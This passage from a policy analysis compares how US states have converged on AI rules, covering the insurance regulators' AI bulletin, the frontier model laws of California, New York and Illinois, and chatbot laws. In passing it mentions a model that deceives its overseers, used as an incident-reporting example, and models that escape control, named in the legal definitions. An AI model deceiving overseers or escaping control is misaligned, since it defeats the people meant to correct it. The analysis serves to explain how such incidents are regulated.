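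The NAIC counts 16 jurisdictions for the same changes, which is fewer than half. The difference is most likely because Parson and colleagues also counted states that reached similar rules by other means. Either number could be right, depending on whether we count states that adopted the model law's text or states that have rules on the same subject.

Some insurance rules do stay identical across states, because states adopt a document that the NAIC can keep amending. The Valuation Manual sets out how much life insurers must reserve for future claims. In August 2026, 51 jurisdictions approved 14 amendments to it in a single vote. State valuation laws refer to the manual, so legislatures do not have to pass each change. The accreditation standards treat the NAIC's accounting manual similarly. An AI law could do the same by requiring companies to follow an outside technical standard, though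 the legislature would be giving some of its power to whoever writes the standard.

### The Uniform Law Commission's record

The Uniform Law Commission has no accreditation program, and usually no federal deadline, to push states to adopt its laws. Its greatest success is the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, bank payments, secured loans and other business dealings. Pennsylvania passed the code first, in 1953, and by the late 1960s every state except Louisiana had adopted it. Louisiana later adopted most of the code but never the part on sales. Lenders and merchants who dealt across state lines gained directly from having the same rules in each state, and few voters had strong feelings about them.

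Many of the commission's other acts reached only a handful of states. Larry Ribstein and Bruce Kobayashi's *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws* (1996) concluded that legislatures tended to adopt the acts for which uniformity brought real benefits, and passed over many others. On that view, a low adoption count can mean that states had good reason to pass over an act.

States responded very differently to two acts that the commission finished in 1999. Every state except New York has passed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which gives electronic signatures and records the same legal force as paper ones. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act set contract rules for software and online information. Consumer groups, librarians and many state attorneys general thought it favored software companies, and only Virginia and Maryland passed it. Several other states passed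 laws to shield their residents from it.

Federal law helped the electronic signatures act succeed. In 2000 Congress passed a statute that lets a state replace the main federal rule on electronic signatures by enacting the commission's text. That gave states a reason to adopt the official wording with few changes, although some had already passed the act. The software act had no such help, but organized opposition hurt it more. Critics similarly said that Workday's model bill on AI hiring tools favored the companies it would regulate.

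### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Insurance regulation has advantages that AI law lacks. In every state, one official regulates insurance with a staff of specialists. Responsibility for AI is split among attorneys general, privacy agencies, labor and civil rights agencies, insurance departments and others, and the split differs by state. Those officials have no common body that votes on model AI rules. The multistate working group convened by Connecticut's James Maroney spread ideas among legislators, but it could not penalize a state that ignored them.

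The NAIC is also permanent. Its members meet three times a year with many of the same companies and consumer advocates, who expect to negotiate again on the next model law. An insurer needs a license in each state where it does business, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. Most AI companies don't need a license, and a legislator who sponsors an AI bill may leave office before it passes.

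In 2004 states were also collecting an estimated $12 billion a year in insurance premium taxes, which many regulators and legislators thought the federal proposal for uniform rules would threaten. Because states wanted to keep regulating insurance, they shared a reason to make their rules look uniform. They have no comparable revenue from AI that a federal law would take away. Federal AI proposals have also mostly sought to displace state laws, whereas the insurance statutes rewarded states for passing a common law.

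These differences suggest that an AI model text without a penalty will spread more slowly than the 7% to 8% a year of similar insurance models, at least if adoption means enacting something close to the text. The NAIC also picks subjects that need uniform rules and requires two-thirds votes, so even its weakly backed models start with more support than most AI drafts.

But the insurance record is less useful for predicting how fast states will legislate. Voters rarely ask their representatives about insurer receivership, while parents do ask about chatbots. Laws on popular subjects can spread without a shared text, and legislators who want credit for their own bill have little reason to copy one. States may therefore pass laws on the same AI subjects faster than they did in insurance, but take longer to adopt the same wording.

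States could create some pressure to converge by accepting each other's AI audits only where their standards match. Accreditation saves insurers from repeated examinations in a similar way, by letting one state's examination serve the others. Illinois already requires annual outside audits of frontier developers. If other states adopted audit rules and agreed to such terms, developers would have a reason to lobby for matching laws, as insurers do in states that might lose accreditation. The incentive would be strong only if several states required audits, because a developer that needs just one audit gains nothing from having other states accept it.

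## The insurance regulators' AI bulletin, state by state

In December 2023, NAIC members adopted a model bulletin on how insurers should use AI systems. By the end of 2024, 21 jurisdictions had issued it, but adoption nearly stopped after that.

### What the bulletin asks of insurers

Suppose a car insurer buys a model that estimates repair costs from photographs and uses it to settle claims. Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes what the insurer's regulator would expect:

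1. **A written program.** The insurer keeps a written program for the AI systems that make or support its insurance decisions, including the photo model.
2. **Governance.** Named people from underwriting, claims, data science, legal and other departments share responsibility for the program, with a clear chain of command.
3. **Testing.** The insurer checks the quality and possible bias of its data, validates the model before relying on it and tests it again afterward.
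4. **Control of vendors.** The insurer looks into the company that sold it the model. Where appropriate, its contract lets it audit the vendor and requires the vendor to cooperate with regulators.
5. **Readiness for inquiries.** The insurer keeps records, because an examiner may ask for them during an investigation.

The bulletin also calls on insurers to disclose their use of AI to customers. The controls should match the risk, which depends on the kind of decision, the harm a mistake could do, how much people are involved in the final decision, how well the insurer can explain the result, and how much it relies on outside data and models. A model that denies claims by itself needs closer control than one that sorts mail.

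### Why regulators chose guidance

The bulletin interprets existing state laws on market conduct, corporate governance and unfair trade practices. Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's insurance commissioner, reminded her colleagues of this before the vote, according to Hilton (2023), in *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. Commissioners therefore needed no new statute. Alaska issued the bulletin on February 1, 2024, 59 days after the NAIC adopted it, when a model law would still have lacked a sponsor in most states.

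Issuing guidance also let the regulators act before they agreed on the hardest question, what counts as bias. The draft used the word "bias" in five places. An insurers' trade group, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), objected that this created a standard with no basis in the underlying laws. A consumer advocate, Birny Birnbaum, proposed replacing it with "unfair discrimination", a term that insurance law already uses, but regulators were uncomfortable with that. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, preferred to delete "bias" because "we don't really have agreement on what it is". The committee sent the bulletin forward with Iowa abstaining, and eleven months later Iowa issued it too.

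The resulting bulletin does not define bias or harm. It refers instead to "adverse consumer outcomes" that violate existing insurance standards, as Hilton (2026) explains in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*. That wording made the bulletin easy to accept in states that disagree about discrimination, but it leaves each state to decide what an insurer must test for.

### Adoption slowed near half

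The NAIC (2026) list of adoptions, as of May 1, 2026, shows 25 jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia and 24 states. A lawyer on an NAIC panel gave the same total a month later. The table applies the yearly adoption rate from the earlier sections. Its last column leaves out California, Colorado, New York and Texas, which the NAIC lists separately because they have their own insurance rules or guidance.

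| Period | Without the bulletin at the start | Adoptions | Adoption rate | Rate without the four states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 56 | 21 | 37.5% | 40.4% |
| 2025 | 35 | 4 | 11.4% | 12.9% |
| January to April 2026 | 31 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Adoption of the bulletin began to slow during 2024, with thirteen jurisdictions adopting it in the first half of the year and eight in the second. Delaware, New Jersey and Wisconsin adopted it by mid-March 2025, and only Hawaii has done so since, in December 2025. The lack of adoptions in the first four months of 2026 proves little by itself, because the 2025 rate would have produced only about one in that time.

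The rate averaged about 22% a year over the whole period, well above the 7% to 8% for model laws without a binding requirement but below the 33% for the group capital changes, which accreditation required. So a text that needs no vote can spread quickly even without a penalty for not adopting it, as the guidance on AI in schools also did.

But adoption slowed sharply after 2024. If every jurisdiction had been equally likely to act, at 22% a year, about 12 would have adopted the bulletin in 2024 and about 10 in 2025. The actual numbers were 21 and 4. The formula that limits the number of open states fits much better. If only 26 of the 56 jurisdictions were ever open to the bulletin, 81% of them adopted it in 2024 and 80% of the remainder in 2025, leaving one. The figure of 26 was chosen to fit the data, and a new commissioner could change a state's position within weeks. Still, the fit suggests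 that nearly every department that wanted the bulletin adopted it early.

The 31 jurisdictions without the bulletin are the four states with their own rules, the five territories and 22 other states. The 24 adopting states divide evenly between twelve that voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and twelve that voted for Kamala Harris, which makes the bulletin more bipartisan than most AI rules. But Trump won 31 states, including 18 of the 22 with neither the bulletin nor a listed rule of their own, so party explains some of the pattern. Geography matters too. Every New England state except Maine has issued the bulletin, and no state on the Gulf Coast has. This is consistent with insurance departments following their neighbors, as Alexander and colleagues found they do with model laws.

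### Four states with their own rules

Half the states have the bulletin, but the four most populous, California, Texas, Florida and New York, do not. Together they hold about a third of the country's people, and California, Texas and New York are also among the largest insurance markets. Florida has no listed rule of its own either.

Three of the four separate rules are older than the NAIC bulletin. Texas issued a bulletin on insurers' use of data from outside companies in September 2020. California followed in June 2022 with one on allegations of racial bias in marketing, pricing, underwriting and claims. Colorado's regulation took effect in November 2023, three weeks before the NAIC vote. Only New York chose a separate text when the common one was already available, issuing its circular letter in July 2024.

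Colorado and New York go further than the NAIC on discrimination:

| | NAIC bulletin | Colorado regulation, as amended in 2025 | New York circular letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Guidance | Regulation under a 2021 statute | Guidance |
| Reach | AI at every stage, from product design to claims | Life, car and health insurers that use outside consumer data, or models built on it | Underwriting and pricing |
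| Testing for discrimination | Encourages testing and leaves the method to the insurer | Requires a system designed to detect and correct racial discrimination | Expects the insurer to show that a model does not discriminate unfairly before using it |

New York's letter also describes how to test a model. An insurer should check whether the model has a disproportionate effect on a protected group and, if so, ask whether there is a legitimate reason for the effect and whether a less discriminatory method would work. The NAIC's text has no such sequence.

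Reporting requirements also differ. The NAIC's text has insurers prepare records in case a regulator asks for them, while Colorado's regulation requires a report every year. Fred Karlinsky, an insurance lawyer at Greenberg Traurig, told regulators in June 2026 that "proactive bias testing with annual attestations" was an emerging best practice, citing Colorado and New York as examples, according to NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026).

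Colorado could go further because its legislature had already passed a law on insurance discrimination in 2021. A commissioner who copied the regulation in a state without such a law would invite a lawsuit. The four rules may keep changing. In November 2026, California's insurance department asked insurers for information on their use of AI and planned a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026).

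### What a list of adoptions leaves out

The NAIC warns, as it does for its data security map, that a state on this list may not have adopted the whole text. Quarles found in March 2025 that jurisdictions had adopted it with little or no material change. A year later an NAIC representative said, more cautiously, that about half the states had adopted it "in full or in part". Most departments issued a bulletin, but Washington issued a "technical assistance advisory", Virginia an administrative letter and Hawaii a commissioner's memorandum. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the 25 texts.

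The list also doesn't cover enforcement. In *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin*, written for the law firm Holland & Knight, Selarnick and McKeon (2025) had seen no significant enforcement by May 2025, when most of the bulletins were about a year old.

Whether insurers behave alike is harder to judge. A national insurer has good reason to build one AI program for all its states, and Quarles advises insurers everywhere to treat the bulletin as best practice. Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik, a lawyer who advises insurers, told regulators that companies were making real progress on AI inventories and board oversight. But in August 2026, when Ommen asked Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, whether written procedures were becoming standard, he said that most of what he learned came from conversations and that he had not seen much documentation, according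 to NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). AM Best does not collect this information systematically, so his impression is only a rough guide, but it matters because a written program is the first thing the bulletin calls for.

### A common set of questions

The NAIC's main project since the bulletin is a questionnaire that examiners can use to find out what insurers do with AI. The regulators first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) lists the questionnaire's four parts, which cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems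 and the data behind its models.

Twelve states began trying the questionnaire in March 2026. Eight of them had issued the bulletin: Connecticut, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. California and Colorado have their own rules, while Florida and Louisiana have neither the bulletin nor rules of their own. An insurer in Florida may therefore have to describe its AI governance to an examiner in much the same terms as one in Connecticut, although Florida never told insurers what it expects. If practice in insurance converges, the questionnaire may contribute more than the bulletin.

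However, the questions may not stay the same. Some states used the supplement in examinations they had already planned, others sent it as a stand-alone questionnaire, and each could change or add questions. In a later draft, NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a regulator can either set the threshold at which a model counts as material or ask the company what threshold it used, so two insurers with identical systems could report different numbers of models.

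Insurers have pushed back on the project since before the pilot began. Hilton (2025), in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported heavy criticism from trade groups. NAMIC asked for clearer definitions and a tighter scope, and asked whether the supplement would cover ordinary predictive models. The later draft counts generalized linear models, the statistical formulas insurers have long used to set prices, as machine learning, but it lets an examiner stop after the first part of the questionnaire. The draft also defines agentic AI as systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Wilson-Bilik had pointed out that the 2023 bulletin does not address the risks of such systems. Updating the bulletin would be slow, since each of the 25 departments would have to issue its own revision.

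The working group planned to present the seventh version for adoption at the NAIC's meeting in Dallas on November 14–17, 2026.

### Vendors, and a possible law

The bulletin reaches data and model vendors only through their contracts with insurers. According to NAIC (2025) minutes, regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont drafted a framework to regulate them directly. Under the December 2025 draft, vendors would have to register with state insurance departments, according to the law firm Foley's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update*.

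That draft applied to every line of insurance. By July 2026 the regulators had limited the first phase to pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes car and home policies, as NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026) sets out. The new draft still drew 11 comment letters. Critics objected that vendors would have to certify compliance they could not control. Other letters complained that states would protect confidential filings to different degrees, or that the framework repeated reviews states already carry out. The drafters hoped for a vote at the Dallas meeting.

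A model law on AI is much further off. In May 2025 the NAIC's working group asked the public whether it should write one, and spent most of an August meeting hearing the answers (Mondaq, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*, 2025). By the fall, regulators were split into two camps (Hilton, *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*, 2025).

A law could create duties and penalties that the bulletin cannot, but it would probably spread far more slowly. If it spread at the usual pace of NAIC models that states are not required to adopt, about 18 of the 56 jurisdictions would have it after five years. More than that issued the bulletin in its first 13 months. The National Council of Insurance Legislators has been drafting its own AI model act, so state legislatures could end up choosing between two texts.

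## Frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois enacted nearly identical statutes for frontier developers within ten months of each other, although nobody had written a model law and states face no penalty for not regulating these developers. This is the strongest example of states converging by copying one another.

### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener sponsored California's first frontier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models whose training cost at least $100 million and took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. According to CSIS, it would also have put duties on auditors and on the companies that supply developers with computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense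 of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 recommended more transparency, including outside testing of models and protection for employees who report dangers. By then Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, which MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes as part of a broader effort on transparency and industrial policy. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sought to carry out the experts' recommendations and was "much narrower than its predecessor".

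Legislators narrowed the bill further before it passed. They added mandatory outside evaluations in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote. They also dropped a clause that would have had the attorney general propose rules for smaller developers if those developers became dangerous. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

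Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law does little to address his objection to SB 1047, because it keeps the 10^26 threshold and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The industry's opposition to the earlier bill's heavier duties probably influenced his veto more than his stated reason did. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, his signing statement described the new law as a blueprint for other states.

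### New York adopts California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. The version it passed based coverage partly on the cost of training and would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too great a risk.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A New York governor can sign a bill after agreeing with legislative leaders on changes, called chapter amendments, that the legislature will pass later. In this case, the amendments were meant to match many of California's provisions, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

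The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with what was more or less a new law. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026.

New York copied even the preamble of California's law. The California statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens by finding that "California is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", and New York's opens with the same sentence about New York. Both also mention AI's promise for "wildfire forecasting and prevention", although wildfires are a more pressing concern in California.

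### Illinois borrows from both

In early 2026, Illinois legislators could have passed Senator Bill Cunningham's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published safety documents. The legislature instead passed SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6.

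The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines parts of California's and New York's laws. Its whistleblower rules come from California, because New York had dropped its own. It follows New York in setting a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, raising fines for repeat violations, and imposing a duty to register with the state and pay part of the cost of oversight. It also repeats an apparent drafting error. New York's law fines anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering, but neither that law nor the Illinois bill defines the term.

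| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training, including later fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | More than $500 million in revenue the year before | Same | Same |
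| Safety framework | Must publish and follow one that covers ten topics | Same ten topics, "in detail" | Same ten topics |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it threatens lives | 72 hours; 24 hours if it threatens lives | 72 hours; 24 hours if it threatens lives |
| Outside audit | None, but developers disclose any use of outside evaluators | Same as California | Every year |
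| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who enforces | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and can write rules | Attorney general, who also receives incident reports along with the emergency management agency |
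| Federal rules that can replace the state's | Incident reporting, if at least as strict | Same, with copies to the state | The whole act, if the federal rule also requires comparable audits |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

The ten framework topics and the definitions of catastrophic risk match almost word for word across the three laws, apart from cross-references. All three define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only cases in which the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control.

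Some differences described in commentary are not in the legal texts. Davis Wright Tremaine lists an anonymous channel for employees, with monthly updates to the person who reported, as an Illinois addition to California's approach, but California's statute includes both. CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day reporting deadline, but the bill sets it at 72 hours.

The reporting deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. In New York and Illinois, the clock starts once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, whereas in California it starts when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that gets strong evidence on March 1 that a model deceived its overseers must report to New York and Illinois by March 4. If it confirms the deception on March 10, and discovery means confirmation, it has until March 25 to report to California.

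### The Illinois audit

Illinois added one large duty, an annual independent audit. It applies to a large developer from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first meets the revenue test, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

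This is a compliance audit, which is narrower than a safety test. The auditor checks whether the developer did what the law requires, including following its own framework. Since the developer writes that framework, a company with modest commitments could pass easily. But the auditor must also assess internal controls and explain any material deviations, which a developer's own reports might leave out.

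Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that few firms may qualify as auditors. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. Audits do not begin until 2028, which gives the industry about a year and a half to build that expertise, as MultiState points out. The delay also gives opponents time to seek changes.

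### Why the texts match

The laws affect very few companies. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations as of May 2026: two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Developers rarely publish these figures, and KPMG expects the number of covered models to grow quickly by 2030. Still, the same few firms lobby in every capitol, and most legislators have none of them in their districts.

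Many of the same experts were involved in both the American and European efforts. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned and helped lead work on the European code of practice. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a group working on the code. The 10^26 threshold comes from President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has since revoked.

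The laws also built largely on existing practice. According to the California and New York preambles, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law should make such reporting mandatory and consistent. A developer can meet the duty to publish a transparency report by putting the information in the model card it releases with a new model.

Support from some companies made California's text the safe choice for sponsors in other states. According to Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Anthropic backed SB 53 early, though it would have preferred a federal rule. It had also published its own proposal for legislators to use. OpenAI came around later, as part of its "reverse federalism". A sponsor who copies California's law knows that the largest developers will accept it, while each addition reopens the negotiation. CSIS suggests that the final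 version of SB 53 created a "lock-in effect" on later bills.

The lock-in is not complete, since Illinois legislators added a duty that California and New York had both abandoned. They had support from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the case is weak evidence of whether a state could add a duty that the largest developers oppose.

The best explanation for why New York's wording is so close to California's is that Hochul wanted the two laws to match and used her power over the bill to get it. Company preferences alone do not explain the similarity. Hansen and colleagues found that states with well-staffed legislatures usually rewrite what they borrow, and New York's legislature had already written its own bill. If Hochul had signed the June version unchanged, two of the country's largest states would have had quite different frontier laws, and Illinois would have had no common text to follow.

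### The California effect

A law can also spread through company practice, without any other state enacting it. The California effect, in which companies follow a large market's strictest rule everywhere, depends on four conditions:

1. The market is too valuable to leave.
2. Following its rule does not break another state's rule.
3. Running separate versions costs more than applying the strict rule everywhere.
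4. The state can detect violations and punish them.

An essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog illustrates the third condition by comparing AI models with pork. A farmer can build roomier pens for the pigs whose meat goes to California and keep the old pens for the rest. A developer cannot practically train a separate model for each state, because a training run can take months and a second model is "a billion dollar undertaking". Any state rule that changes training therefore changes the product for everyone. The essay warns that contradictory state laws could then interfere with AI development across the country.

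The three laws require documents, reports and adherence to a framework that each company writes for itself, but they do not tell developers how to train a model. Some of these requirements spread to other states more easily than others. A framework on a company's website is public everywhere, and one document can satisfy all three states. The Illinois audit of the largest developers should spread in the same way, because the framework that auditors examine covers all of a company's frontier models and anyone can read the published report.

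Incident reports are easier to separate by state. A developer could file with New York within three days and with California nearly two weeks later, though it will probably use one internal process that meets the shorter deadline. Whistleblower rights may not spread beyond the states that require them, because a company can follow different employment rules in different offices.

A ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one in New York's original bill, might spread less than these milder duties, because a company could comply by blocking users in New York and selling the model everywhere else. The company might not want to lose a market that large, but a smaller state would have less leverage.

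Enforcement is the least certain condition. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to it, and much less for the largest. A lawsuit by a state attorney general might harm a company's reputation more than the fine would. From January 1, 2027, California's emergency office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which should give some idea of whether developers are reporting them.

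It is also hard to tell what the laws have changed, because the largest developers were already publishing frameworks before SB 53. Stronger evidence of the laws' effect would come from companies that published nothing until a law required it, or from audits that lead developers to change their practice in every state.

### Where the pattern stops

All three states have Democratic governors and legislatures. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) covers only these three. Two of the 49 states other than California adopted such laws in a little over a year, a rate of just under 4% a year. That is about half the rate for insurance model laws without a binding requirement, but it is very uncertain because it is based on only two adoptions. New York had also chosen to regulate before California acted.

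Some Republicans appear open to such laws, however. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies the Illinois bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the law as modeled on California's and New York's. Republican legislators may find it easier to support such a bill in a Democratic-led state than in one where their own party would have to bring it to a vote.

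Bills in two other states had not passed by June 2026, when CSIS's comparison ends. The Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, closely follows California's law, with the same revenue test and optional outside evaluation. Its delay suggests that an existing law to copy and a Democratic-led legislature are not enough for quick passage.

Michigan's HB 4668 would depart from the common text. It covers a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million in total over the previous year. CSIS thinks this test may be meant to cover DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model with a low reported training cost. The bill requires outside audits but lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS thinks Michigan's legislators may drop the unusual parts as the bill advances, as New York's did.

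Virginia and Connecticut have enacted a different model, which relies on independent verification organizations, outside bodies that check AI systems. States that agree on the need for outside scrutiny can still choose different ways to provide it.

CSIS identifies four ways in which frontier proposals differ: who has duties, which models count, which risks count, and how much harm makes a risk catastrophic. California, New York and Illinois differ only slightly on these points, mainly because Illinois also sets requirements for auditors. The European Union differs from them much more. It applies its heaviest duties to models trained with 10^25 operations or more, which by Epoch AI's estimates would add about fifteen models to those the states cover, and its code of practice also covers risks such as large-scale manipulation. A developer that complies with the state laws may therefore still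 not meet the European rules.

Lawyers also disagree about how much the remaining differences matter. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls the amended act "another unique state standard", mainly because of its 72-hour deadline. That description seems too strong, because the act's definitions and framework duties match California's. But New York's new office can write its own rules and ask for more reports, while California's law gives its agency no such general power. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

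The thresholds could diverge too. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The thresholds are in the text of each of the three frontier laws, so if California lowers its threshold, New York and Illinois will keep the old one until their legislatures act. By contrast, changes to the insurance regulators' Valuation Manual can take effect in dozens of states at once because state laws refer to it.

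## Chatbot laws and high-risk AI laws

At the end of 2025, only New York and California had laws on companion chatbots. By September 2026, ten more states had passed such laws. By contrast, no other state enacted an equivalent of Colorado's 2024 act on AI in high-risk decisions, such as hiring and lending, and Colorado itself abandoned the act.

### From two states to twelve

New York's chatbot law came first, but California's, signed in October 2025, was the first with duties specific to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*. Washington and Oregon enacted laws in March, and Idaho and Nebraska in April. Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Iowa and Rhode Island followed by the summer.

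Ten of the 48 states that lacked a law adopted one in well under a year, a rate of 21%. States adopted the insurance regulators' AI bulletin, which needed no legislative vote, at about the same average rate.

Four of the twelve adopters, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, are Republican-led states that voted for Donald Trump in 2024. The other eight, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, have Democratic governors and legislatures. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records final votes of 33 to 3 and 59 to 1 for California's law. Colorado's floor vote was closer, at 40 to 24, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 21 2026* (2026).

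Nebraska's senators voted 49 to 0 for a bill on farmers' data that included the chatbot rules. They had attached the rules to it because the original chatbot bill had stalled, as LegiScan's *NE LB525* (2026) shows.

Some of these laws share text. In March 2026, *Six states, one playbook*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, described strikingly similar bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All were structured like Oregon's bill, but they limited lawsuits and narrowed when the rules for minors apply, and most exempted chatbots built into another service. All six states except Arizona now have a chatbot law.

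Idaho and Nebraska have nearly the same chatbot statute. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) and the chatbot part of the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) ban the same four kinds of humanlike statements to minors, in the same order. Both cap civil penalties at $500,000 and take effect on July 1, 2027. The differences are small. For example, Idaho exempts chatbots in video games, and Nebraska's rules on responding to suicidal users also cover self-harm.

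It is unclear who wrote the common text. Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, but neither the company nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about its role. A lobbyist for the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said he had seen no model bill, but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see". Kim's dissertation found that states rarely reused text from each other's AI legislation, but its data ended in 2025, before these bills.

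### Shared duties and different details

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an analysis for privacy professionals, describes the twelve laws as "more alike than they are different". All twelve require companies to disclose that their chatbots are AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. But in California, Connecticut, Idaho and Nebraska, companies have to make the disclosure to adults only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human.

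The laws differ most in which products they cover. Most apply to chatbots that act like people and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any service open to the public that mainly simulates conversation, whether or not it works as a companion. Nearly all the laws exempt business tools such as customer-service bots, but Hawaii's does not, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*.

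The laws also differ in how they treat minors. Most protect users whom the company knows, or has reason to know, are minors. Colorado and Georgia require companies to make a commercially reasonable effort to estimate age, though in Georgia the effort need only be proportionate to the risk that minors will reach sexual content. As of September, New York and Rhode Island imposed no extra duties on companies to protect minors.

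Several published comparisons misdescribe Connecticut's chatbot rules. *Unpacking SB5* (2026), an alert from the law firm DLA Piper, came out the week before the governor was expected to sign the bill. It describes a ban on offering minors any chatbot that "is capable of" harmful behavior, such as romantic talk or putting validation ahead of accuracy. Since almost any general chatbot can do these things if a user pushes hard enough, DLA Piper warned that the law might keep minors off chatbots altogether. Tobey and colleagues repeated this description in September.

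The enacted text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), has no such ban. A company may offer a companion chatbot to minors if it has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed behaviors. The description probably came from an earlier version of the bill. The difference matters because a company can comply even if its chatbot sometimes engages in those behaviors, and because the industry will help decide its own standards.

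### One chatbot in three states

Suppose a company sells a stand-alone app whose character, Robin, remembers past conversations and talks like a friend. In August 2027 three 15-year-olds, in California, Nebraska and Connecticut, each chat with Robin from 4:00 to 7:30 p.m., and the company knows their ages. The table lists the company's duties under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) and the Nebraska and Connecticut statutes. It omits California's second chatbot law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026.

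| | California, 2025 law | Nebraska | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that Robin is an AI | A disclosure, then a notice at 7:00 that also suggests a break | A permanent label, or notices at 4:00 and 7:00 | A permanent label, or notices at 4:00, 5:00, 6:00 and 7:00 |
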